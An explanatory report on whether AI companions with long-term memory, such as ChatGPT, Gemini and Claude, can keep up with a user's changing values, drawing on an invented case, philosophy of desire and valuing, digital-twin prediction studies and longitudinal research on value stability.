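# Can an AI companion that remembers a person's whole life keep up with that person's changing values?

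## What the question asks, and what assistants remember today

An AI companion is an assistant that talks with one person over years and keeps a record of what it learns. The large chat assistants are becoming companions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all carry details from one conversation into the next. The oldest of these memory features dates from 2024, but the companies want them to cover a much longer period. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how AI companies market memory, quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that its assistant Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are".

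What people consider important sometimes changes over their lives. A record spanning decades could reveal such a change, since it would contain both the person's old statements and their new conduct. But the assistant could miss the change if it keeps answering from a description it wrote ten years earlier. The question is whether an assistant with such a record can understand what the person cares about now and act on it.

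The *record* is everything the companion has stored about the person, including conversations, notes and summaries. The *profile* is a short description of the person that the companion draws from the record and uses when it answers. A whole history is too long to include in every answer, so the model relies mostly on the profile and a few passages from the record. The profile can be badly out of date even when the record is complete and accurate.

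A *fact* is something true of the person's circumstances whatever they feel about it, such as an address, a diagnosis or a sister's name. A *preference* is a liking for one option over another in some situation, such as a window seat on a plane. A *value* is something a person considers important across many situations and treats as a reason for choosing, such as independence or being a good parent. These categories can overlap. "I'm vegetarian" can be a fact about someone's diet, a taste or a moral conviction. An assistant that only suggests recipes doesn't need to know which, but it would if the user asked whether to take a job with a meat packer.

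### Ines

Ines, an invented person, tells her companion at 30 that her career comes first. The companion stores the sentence, and for years it is a good guide to her. At 41 her father falls ill, and Ines begins to refuse weekend work. She doesn't tell her employer or the companion why, and only asks the companion to help her word the refusals politely. Then her firm offers her a promotion abroad, and she asks the companion what she should do.

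Suppose the companion looks up what Ines has said about work, finds the sentence and recommends that she accept. It has recalled her statement correctly and would pass a test on what she once said about her career. The advice may still be bad, because it assumes that what she said eleven years ago describes her now.

The companion could also make the opposite mistake, concluding from the refusals that family now comes first and discouraging her from taking the offer. The refusals could have several explanations. Her father may need her on Saturdays for a few months while her ambitions remain unchanged, in which case she might want help asking for a later start date. She may have come to care more about being near her family than about getting ahead. Perhaps she always cared about both and never had to choose. Or she may be worn out or have fallen out with her manager, and her father has little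 to do with it. In each case, the sentence from age 30 is still an accurate record of what she said.

Google has published a small example of the same gap. When the company gave Gemini access to users' email and photos, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) warned that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead the assistant to assume that the user loves golf. The user in the example doesn't love golf, but goes to the course out of love for a son. The photos accurately show where the user was but not why, so the assistant has to get the reason from somewhere else.

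### What ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice in a little over two years. The first version, from April 2024, was a list of *saved memories*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that ChatGPT added to this list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and the saved memories also became outdated.

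In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls *dreaming*, which builds a memory from many past chats without the user having to ask. For a year it supplemented the saved list, because it was not yet good enough to work alone. The present system, covered in Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (4 June 2026), relies on an improved form of dreaming. It writes a profile in continuous prose, with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel (The Decoder, *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*).

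Users can read a summary of this profile and correct it, but the summary may omit details, as OpenAI explains on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and, in some regions and plans, connected apps such as Gmail. So a user could check the summary, find nothing wrong, and still get an answer based on an old conversation that the summary leaves out.

OpenAI states three aims for memory:

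- to carry useful context forward, so that what the user says once is there in later chats;
- to follow preferences and constraints, so that a user who mentions being vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions from then on;
- to stay current as time passes.

OpenAI's own tests show large gains on all three measures. Recall of facts rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 in 2025 and 82.8 in 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* puts preference-following at 55.3 per cent in 2025 and 71.3 in 2026; The Decoder gives 31.4 for 2024. The score for staying current rose the most between 2025 and 2026, from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent.

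OpenAI's examples of staying current, though, involve changed facts that are easy to detect, because the original statement more or less contains its own expiry date. In one, a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, and then Sunday arrives. In the other, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting recommendations for Singaporean takeaways. With dreaming, ChatGPT revises its note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there in July 2026. A value such as "My career comes first" has no such date. It could stop being true on any day, or never, and the passing of eleven years is at most weak evidence that it has.

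The aim of following preferences works against staying current. OpenAI says ChatGPT should take actions consistent with a stated preference "going forward", and doesn't say when the preference lapses. Most vegetarians want that. For Ines, it means ChatGPT puts her career first until she objects. OpenAI may well intend staying current to cover changed preferences too, and its help page invites users to tell ChatGPT when something is outdated. But in all the cases it presents, information goes out of date because time passes. A score of 75.1 on such cases is weak evidence that ChatGPT would keep up with Ines, especially since researchers who test recall and updating separately find that a system can be good at one and poor at the other.

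### Gemini and Claude

Gemini works from a wider record. Google let it use past chats to personalise answers for paying subscribers in 2025 and for free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Since January 2026, some users have also been able to connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, whose archives can be far older than Gemini.

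An assistant has to select from that much material. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, and that a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore built a step that finds and condenses the pieces the model will see. The finding part is called *retrieval*, and the assistant's answer depends heavily on it. For Ines's question about the promotion, the useful pieces might be a hospital appointment in her email and a run of polite refusals, neither of which is obviously related to promotions.

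Until recently, users had no easy way to see what Gemini remembered about them. In November 2026, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* on a new page that sorts these memories into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the page and check a history of changes. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Ellis (2026) reports in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* getting it to work on a free account abroad and using it to delete the fact that Ellis owned two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, though it remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats.

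The change history is promising because it could keep a shift in values visible, which several research designs for memory also try to do. However, values have no category of their own, so "My career comes first" would presumably be filed under work or preferences, perhaps alongside a minor preference like the window seat.

Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google also deletes a user's stored Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. On the default setting, Google would have deleted Ines's sentence from the chat history before she turned 32. Anything that survived would be in a summary, without the conversation it came from.

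In January 2026, Google's Venkatachary conceded that Gemini will not always register a major life change such as a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It can also miss corrections, recommending a steakhouse a week after a user says "I don't usually eat steak". Gemini also shows what Google calls "tunnel vision", such as planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. That preference is real and up to date, but Gemini applies it where it does not belong. Newer models may do better, but these failures are close to the ones Ines would meet.

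Anthropic brought memory to all Claude users in March 2026, as Glennon notes in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*. That memory was a running summary, but most users now have a different system. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude keeps a set of short files, one per topic, and adds to them during the chat instead of summarising afterwards. Users can read, edit or delete each file. Anthropic's examples again involve facts, with a project deadline that moves to September to illustrate updating and a company's old name to illustrate correction.

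Claude does not save sensitive topics unless the user turns that option on. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, an Anthropic help page, lists health, religious beliefs and politics among these topics. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but many people's values show most clearly in their religion and politics, and an illness in the family might change what someone wants. Anthropic does not specify whether a parent's illness falls under the rule. If it does, Claude's memory would by default keep what Ines once said about work but omit the illness that may have changed her view. On a paid plan, Claude could still find the relevant conversation by searching past chats, if someone or something prompted it to look.

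Anthropic also notes that when a user deletes a conversation, the memory entries from it remain until the user deletes them too. The profile can therefore still include a statement about the user after the only evidence for it has been deleted.

Over eleven years, Ines would probably also change assistants. Google's *Make the switch* describes one way to do this. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary of the user's preferences, and the user then pastes that summary into Gemini. The new companion therefore starts with the old assistant's interpretation of the user. Gaertner objects that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said. Google also offers to import the full chat history, which would at least include the user's original statements.

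### What a companion would have to do

All three companies let users correct what their assistant has stored. A correction from Ines would help a lot, but she has not made one. She may not have put the change into words even for herself, and a person with a sick parent is unlikely to open a settings page to revise a sentence from eleven years ago. The companion would have to do four things without her correction.

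The companion would have to notice that something has changed. If someone who once put her career first and used to agree to weekend work turns it down several times in a row, that is worth attention, though a single refusal means little.

The companion would have to interpret the change. She may be going through a few hard months, what she cares about may have shifted lastingly, or she may have quarreled with her manager. Each explanation calls for different advice about a job abroad, and so far the refusals fit all three.

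Even a companion that somehow knew what Ines wanted at 30, 41 and 50 would have to decide which of those wishes should guide its advice. At 30 she said clearly what she wanted, but at 41 she has acted without saying. At 50 she will live with the result, abroad or at home, and may judge it by standards she didn't hold at either earlier age.

The companion would also have to act. It could recommend an answer, ask her about her father, show her the old statement alongside the recent refusals, or just help her draft the reply she wants and leave the rest alone. Even a companion that understands her correctly can do harm here, for instance by telling her, unasked, that her priorities have changed.

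## How to tell remembering facts from understanding what a person values

Even a complete record of Ines's messages might not show why she refused weekend work. Understanding what she values requires knowing which considerations matter to her, how she weighs them, and when they stop applying.

### One refusal, four layers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort what people want into four layers:

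- *Short-term wants* are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief.
- *Instrumental goals* are practical outcomes a person works towards. People often keep the goal and change the means.
- *Identity* covers lasting commitments to being a certain kind of person.
- *Values* are abstract and relatively persistent, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Psychologists know them best from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

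Kanwal and Tran call all four "preferences". A single refusal to work on a Saturday could come from any of them.

| Layer | Why Ines might refuse | What she might want to do about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term want | She is exhausted and wants to sleep | Decide after a holiday |
| Practical goal | She drives her father to treatment on Saturdays | Ask for a later start date |
| Identity | She sees herself as the daughter who takes care of things | Stay, because leaving would make her feel like someone else |
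| Value | Being close to family now matters more to her than achievement | Turn down this job, and probably the next one like it |

More than one row may be true, and the layers can conflict. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a person works more to support the family, until the hours damage the family life that the money was for. Changing the goal so that it serves the commitment again may resolve the conflict.

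The sentence from age 30 is just as hard to classify. "My career comes first" sounds like a value, but it may have been a practical goal if Ines wanted to save enough to look after her parents one day. In that case, the refusals at 41 serve the same end as the ambition at 30, and a companion that recorded a change of values would be wrong, even though her behaviour has changed a great deal. Kanwal and Tran admit that when there are several layers, it is unclear which one an AI system should treat as authoritative.

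### Why a value is more than a strong preference

Much AI research comes close to the simpler view that a value is just a very strong preference, and that a person's strongest preference is whatever they end up doing. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe values, and that 82 per cent use preferences in their place. They also counted 53 per cent as treating values as static, but that figure is not very reliable because the annotators agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time.

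Philosophers have objected to the shortcut for decades. *Free Will* (Watson, 1982) reprints two essays in which Harry Frankfurt (1971) and Watson (1975) explain why.

Frankfurt distinguishes a *first-order desire*, which is a desire to do something, from a *second-order desire*, which is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. He describes two drug addicts who both give in every time. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other has no preference about which desire to act on. Records of what each addict took and when could be identical, and only the first addict's failed attempts to stop would tell them apart.

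Similarly, Ines might want the promotion as strongly as she did at 30 and wish that she didn't. A companion that measured how eagerly she writes about work would detect that she wants it, but not that she wishes she didn't.

Watson doubts that second-order desires are enough to identify a person's values, because a desire about a desire is still only a desire. It has no special authority unless the person also identifies with it. Watson therefore separates desiring something from *valuing* it, which means judging it to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life.

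Whether someone values a thing depends on why they want it, so knowing what they want is not enough to tell. In one of Watson's examples, which is close to Ines's case, a person may be reluctant to move away from family, and feel guilty at the thought, purely because of upbringing and without judging that staying is right. Even a lifelong reluctance to leave her parents would not prove that Ines values being near them.

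Watson concedes that this distinction is hard to draw from behaviour. What people say is not fully reliable either, since a strong desire can distort their judgement while it lasts. If Ines said on the night of her first big success that her career came first, the companion should store the occasion along with her words. Both theories also have a gap, which Watson acknowledges, because someone who has been indoctrinated could reflect calmly and endorse exactly what the indoctrinators wanted.

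*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar argument to AI. Formally, a preference only orders two options, such as a Saturday at home over a Saturday at the office. Every row of the table above produces that ordering. The paper argues that without the reasons behind the ordering, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

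Their alternative models a decision in three steps. A person *evaluates* each option by several separate standards, *commensurates* the results by working out how they trade off, and then *decides*. For Ines, the standards might be advancement, money and being useful to her father. Her choices could reverse without any change in her values because a Saturday at home, which did her father little good before the illness, now does him a lot. They could also reverse because she trades the standards off differently, even though she rates each option the same as before on every standard. This is closer to what people usually mean by a change in values.

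Ines may also have no ranking for the companion to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't say which of two options is better but don't consider them equal either. If Ines were merely indifferent, a small rise in salary for one option would settle her choice, but she could be offered the rise and remain as torn as before.

### Four tests of understanding

These distinctions suggest tests that a companion could not pass by recall alone. The most obvious is to predict what the person will choose in a situation that isn't in the record. The choice has to depend on which explanation of their earlier choices is right. If the firm offered Ines the promotion at home with free weekends, she might well accept whether she had refused before because of her father's care or because of her own values, so a correct prediction would show little. An offer abroad that paid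 for her father to come too would be more informative. She might take it if she wants to be near him, but probably not if she is worn out or has fallen out with her manager.

A companion should also be able to give the person's reasons. Ines is the obvious person to judge whether it has them right, but her agreement is weak evidence if she has already read the companion's version. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, the doctor Blashki (2026) describes a year-end summary from ChatGPT that found three recurring themes in 909 conversations. The summary was accurate, but Blashki was bothered by having accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict. A better check would be for Ines to write down her reasons before reading the companion's version, then compare the two.

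Suppose Ines refuses to work Saturdays. A companion that understands her reasons, and doesn't just remember her decision, should be able to predict what would change her mind. If she refuses because her father has treatment that day, a new treatment schedule would free her to work. If she refuses because she has come to care more about family than about advancement, the new schedule would make much less difference.

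Over decades, the most important test may be whether the companion notices that an old reason no longer applies. Suppose that at 30 Ines said she put her career first because she was helping to pay off her parents' debts, and that she made the last payment at 36. OpenAI's example of a trip to Singapore went out of date on a known day, but a companion could tell when Ines's statement might be out of date only if it had also stored her reason. The last payment would be a good time to ask whether she still puts her career first, though it would not prove that she had stopped, since people often find new reasons for what they already do.

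### Whether prediction is enough

Someone building a companion might object that all four tests only measure prediction. If the companion can predict what Ines will choose, what reasons she will give and how she will respond to new facts, it is hard to name anything else that would improve its advice. The narrower idea that choices reveal what people want has been wildly successful as a foundation for economics, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant even though they reject it as a full account of human values.

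A system can predict someone correctly and still misunderstand them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is easy to predict, but a companion that foresaw every relapse and ordered the drug for him would have misunderstood what he wanted. A defender of prediction can fairly reply that the companion should have predicted his regret as well. But this makes the person's reasons and attitudes part of what the companion has to predict, so the two sides then disagree about very little in practice.

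They still disagree about how the companion reaches its predictions. It might guess that Ines will refuse the job because most 41-year-olds with a sick parent would. Such guesses could be right most of the time but would fail where Ines differs from those people. The same worry arises when relatives or software predict what an unconscious patient would choose. A score on a limited set of questions may not show whether the companion bases its predictions on what Ines values or only on what people like her tend to do.

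Some philosophers think that even perfect prediction of a person would fall short of knowing them. Lipton (2005) distinguishes knowing a person from knowing facts and from having a skill, and notes that nobody needs the full story about someone to get to know them. Benton (2025), in *The epistemology of interpersonal relations*, argues that knowing someone goes beyond knowing things about them, and treats "second-personal" treatment, or dealing with the other person as a "you", as central. A fan who has memorised a singer's biography does not know the singer in this sense. By contrast, Farkas (2023) holds that interpersonal knowledge is not strictly knowledge and belongs to the study of relationships.

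What this means for a companion depends on which view is right. A talk listed in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy's *The Ockham Society* (2023) separates three possibilities:

- Knowing a person is ordinary knowledge. A companion could then get it from a good enough record.
- It is a special way of getting ordinary knowledge. A companion might reach the same knowledge by another route.
- It is a special kind of knowledge. No record would be enough, however long.

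The dispute matters less than it seems to for advice about a job, because Ines needs the companion to be right about her reasons, and all three views allow for that. The third view is more relevant to the marketing of memory as "being known". Second-personal treatment also has a practical use, because someone who deals with Ines directly can ask her and be corrected. Gaertner observes that, unlike a log, a friend who knows you also forgets, misremembers and checks in, and of these habits a companion would do well to copy checking in.

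### How well models predict a person

Researchers have tested how well *digital twins*, language models given information about a real person, can answer new questions as that person would. A twin's score should be compared with the score a model could get while knowing little or nothing about the person, and with how consistently people answer the same questions a few weeks apart. People often change some answers, so researchers treat this *retest consistency* as a practical ceiling.

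Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The 2024 version of the study became known for a score of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised, meaning that the AI twins were 85 per cent as accurate at reproducing the participants' answers as the participants themselves were when they repeated the survey.

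In a 2026 revision with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, twins that had both interviews and survey answers, except the answers being tested, gave the participant's exact answer 72.8 per cent of the time. Participants matched their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, and dividing the twins' accuracy by that rate gives a normalised score of about 92 per cent. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. That method can't distinguish between any two people, but the normalised scale makes it look good by scoring it at about 75 per cent.

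The same caution applies to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,058 Americans answered over 500 questions in four rounds during early 2025. Its accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7 per cent on questions the researchers had held back, while the participants averaged 81.7 per cent when they answered the same questions again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of about 88 per cent, but random guessing would get about 72 per cent on that same scale. The twins therefore covered a little over half the distance from guessing to the participants' own consistency.

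Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including politics, privacy and hiring algorithms. This was a harder test because much of the material was new. The twins had each person's earlier answers but did no better than a model that knew only 14 demographic details.

| Raw accuracy, per cent | Random guessing | Demographics only | Rich personal data | Person's own retest |
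|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision, exact matches | 35.0 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Toubia and colleagues, partial credit | 59.2 | – | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| Peng and colleagues, partial credit | 62.9 | 74.6 | 74.8 | – |

Personal data did help Peng and colleagues' twins tell people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Both are low, but correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while a full twin might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twin places the second person above the first.

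Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. The twins leaned on demographic stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people do. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and were worse at tracking differences between people on political and socially sensitive questions. These are serious weaknesses in a companion, because people with unusual values most need a system that doesn't assume they are like the average person.

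Park and colleagues' revision suggests that some of this can be fixed. Their best twins agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent, so they had become more like the individual. A newer model may explain part of the improvement, but the questions were also closer to the material the twins had. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but performance on their new studies stayed modest.

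The revision also shows how much of a good score could come from recall. In the interviews, participants stated the answer outright for about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, so the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. That inference takes more than recall, but it relies on general knowledge about students and requires very little understanding of this participant.

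Rich personal data did not improve predictions of choices with money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with another player, twins given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins given only demographics had an error of 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The participants' own retest error was 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them under real incentives. This is discouraging for Ines, whose choice has consequences, although a short game is a poor stand-in for a decision about moving abroad.

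A companion would also have to work with less suitable evidence. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that in both the interview and the questionnaire studies, researchers had collected the data to build twins. A companion's record is mostly a by-product of requests for help. Ines has often asked for help writing polite emails, but she may never have given a two-hour account of her life.

### Why a high score on one date says little about change

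None of these experiments tested whether a twin could keep up with a changing person. *Identity from the Outside* says the 85 per cent figure applies to questionnaires and tasks and is "not longitudinal", meaning that it does not follow people over time. The information about each participant was recent when the researchers tested the twins, so no twin had to choose between what a person said at 30 and what they did at 41.

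A profile that never changes could do very well on such a test. Suppose Ines answers 100 questions at 30 and again at 41, and gives the same answer to 90 of them. A companion that repeats her old answers gets 90 right, a higher raw score than any in the table. Normalising that score by her own consistency over the same period, which is also 90 per cent, raises it to 100 per cent, even though the companion has learned nothing about her since she was 30. All ten of its mistakes are on the questions where she has changed, and the job abroad may depend on one of those.

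Testing on a single date can also make short summaries look better than they are. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, which is encouraging for companions that answer from a short profile. But a summary can preserve what a person thinks today and leave out when and why they came to think it, and that omission would hardly lower accuracy on such a test.

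The difference between accuracy and correlation also matters over time. One companion might always overestimate how much Ines cares about her career but still notice correctly that she cares less than she used to. Another might be nearly right when she is 30 but never update its estimate. The second could score better on average across all her answers, although the first would be more useful when she asks about the promotion. A fairer test would score the ten changed answers separately and count how many of the other 90 the companion had wrongly revised, because a companion that assumes everything has changed would do well on the ten.

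## How much people's values change, and when

The figure of 90 unchanged answers out of 100 was only an illustration. A companion needs a realistic figure, because how it should interpret Ines's refusals depends on how often people's values change. If values rarely change in mid-life, a few months of refused Saturdays probably have some other cause. If a parent's illness often changes what people care about, the companion should take that possibility seriously from the start.

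### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which he set out in 1992. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with similar motives behind neighbouring values and conflicting motives behind opposite ones.

| Group | Values | Shared aim | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success and status | Self-transcendence |
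| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Care for other people and the world | Self-enhancement |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence and new experience | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Keeping things as they are | Openness to change |

The tenth value, hedonism, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

A person can hold opposite values, such as freedom and obedience, without logical contradiction, but some situations force a choice between them. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction.

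In these terms, "My career comes first" is mostly about achievement, and wanting to be near a sick father is closest to benevolence. The two lie on opposite sides of the circle. Because choices like Ines's set one value against another, researchers usually care about relative importance. They subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, so that a score shows how much the person cares about achievement, for example, compared with their other values.

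### Two meanings of stability

"Values are stable" can mean two things. *Rank-order stability* means the people in a group who cared most about achievement at the start still care most about it later. *Mean-level stability* means the group's average concern for achievement hasn't changed.

A group's average can stay stable while its members' ranking changes, and the reverse. If everyone at Ines's firm became slightly less ambitious each year by the same amount, the average would fall but the ranking would stay the same. If half became more ambitious and half less, the average could stay the same even though everyone had changed. A companion advises one person, so a stable group average is little evidence that this person's values have stayed the same.

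Researchers measure rank-order stability by correlating people's earlier and later scores, where 1 means the order did not change. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, in groups going through no particular upheaval. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite lower figures of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years.

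If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on achievement now will also score higher a month later about 86 per cent of the time. At 0.60, the figure is about 70 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Very few people change their values in a month, so the reversals in the other 14 per cent of cases are probably mostly due to noise in the questionnaire. The further drop over two years is a better guide to real change, and it is not trivial.

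### What long studies of adults have found

A systematic review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), covered 19 publications and 25 samples of adults. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, meaning that people tended to keep their positions relative to one another on each value, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The average importance people gave to values changed slightly, but rarely as theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

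Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They too found that values were highly stable. The one exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Their results also show why a companion shouldn't predict how someone will change from the differences between older and younger people. Older participants put more weight on conservation values than younger ones did, but according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary of the detailed results, participants put less weight on them over the three years, and the oldest changed fastest. The older participants may have grown up with different values. People may also have simply given lower ratings the second time, since the averages for all four groups of values fell.

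Smallenbroek and Stanciu's own study covers eleven years, the same length of time as Ines's story. It used data on 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70, though the average participant answered the values questions only about three times. The average importance of achievement fell by 0.015 standard deviations a year. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Over eleven years the decline adds up to about 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to roughly 43rd place out of 100, counting from the least ambitious. Universalism changed fastest, rising by 0.021 standard deviations a year. Benevolence didn't change on average, because it tended to rise among younger adults and fall among older ones.

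Individuals' scores changed more than this slow-moving average, but little of that change followed a steady trend. Between 41 and 55 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the value, was within people rather than between them, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe as value change. Each person's own steady trend accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. Most of the remaining within-person variation must be either ups and downs that don't add up to a trend or measurement error, which is likely to be large here because some of the scales had only one or two questions. If a companion sees someone's apparent interest in achievement dip, the best first guess is that much of the dip will reverse.

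### Whether life events change values

Averages over a whole population mix people who have been through major upheaval with people whose lives have barely changed. Bardi and colleagues ran four studies of who changed and how. In one, 811 pupils with an average age of 15 filled in a values questionnaire at the beginning and end of a school year. When one value became more important to a pupil, the values next to it on the circle tended to rise slightly too, and those opposite it tended to fall. The same broad pattern appeared among British students after three months and after a year, and in a sample of older adults.

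Bardi and colleagues' explanation is that someone who comes to care more about two opposed values will keep facing situations where the two conflict, and over time the discomfort will lead them to care less about one. Some of the trade-off also comes from the scoring, which subtracts each person's average, so a rise in one score has to lower others. But that doesn't explain why the opposite values are the ones that fall. The pattern is loose, though. In the pupil and student samples, the two dimensions of the circle accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people changed.

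This suggests a way to check whether Ines's values have changed. If achievement has become less important to her, benevolence has probably become more important, and the companion might see signs of both. Those signs need to be separate. Refusing to work on a Saturday looks like both less ambition and more devotion, so using it as evidence for each would count it twice. The case would be stronger if she had also stopped asking for help with award applications and started lending money to her brother.

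Bardi and colleagues also found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more. Age made little difference once the researchers took these events into account. But some changes after an event are temporary. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which security became more important to young Finns after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its importance later returned to its earlier level.

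*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to measure how events affect values, combining 35 studies. The overall effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and results varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't think a single overall figure is meaningful. War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94 on conservation values, but that estimate comes from three samples.

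Education is the event researchers have studied most, but the value changes found in those studies look much less impressive next to those in studies where only time passed.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Education | Time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Openness to change | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Pop and David acknowledge that time could explain part of the apparent effect of an event. Another problem is that all the figures are positive, even though the four groups of values compete and can hardly all become more important relative to one another. Pop and David did not set out to test for change in any particular direction, so it is safer to read each figure as the size of a change, not its direction. Even then the figures seem high, since a change of 0.37 would take nearly 18 years at the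 rate Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured for universalism.

Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, analysed nine years of annual questionnaires from 79 Americans whose average age was about 45 at the start. Many reported difficult events, and they varied a lot in how they saw the course of their lives, but neither was related to changes in their values. The researchers suggest that steady values may have helped people get through the hard times.

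The result is relevant because these participants are much closer to Ines in age than the pupils and students Bardi and colleagues studied. But it is easy to overinterpret, because a sample of 79 could miss a modest effect, more than half the participants had a graduate degree, and the questionnaire was not Schwartz's.

My reading of the evidence would be too confident if it gave a number for Ines's case.

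Pop and David's analysis does not include a parent's illness among its kinds of event. A companion can conclude from this research only that big events sometimes change people's values, usually by a small amount, and that many people's values stay more or less the same through them.

### How fast everyday preferences move

Preferences seem to be much less steady. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to build a realistic test of whether AI models detect when a user has changed. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. The released data contain 83,024 ratings.

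Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks. They chose and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated them again at the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. That is a big move on a seven-point scale, such as from mild dislike to strong liking.

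This happened after 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate for people like these is between 13.2 and 21.9 per cent. The result depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

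The data don't yet show that a new experience has about a one in six chance of changing several related preferences, because Li and colleagues don't report how often ratings move this much when no event takes place. Ratings can also change because people misread questions, answer in a hurry or have a bad day. If one rating in eight jumped by three points for reasons like these, independently of the others, two or more of the six would jump about 17 per cent of the time even if the events had no effect.

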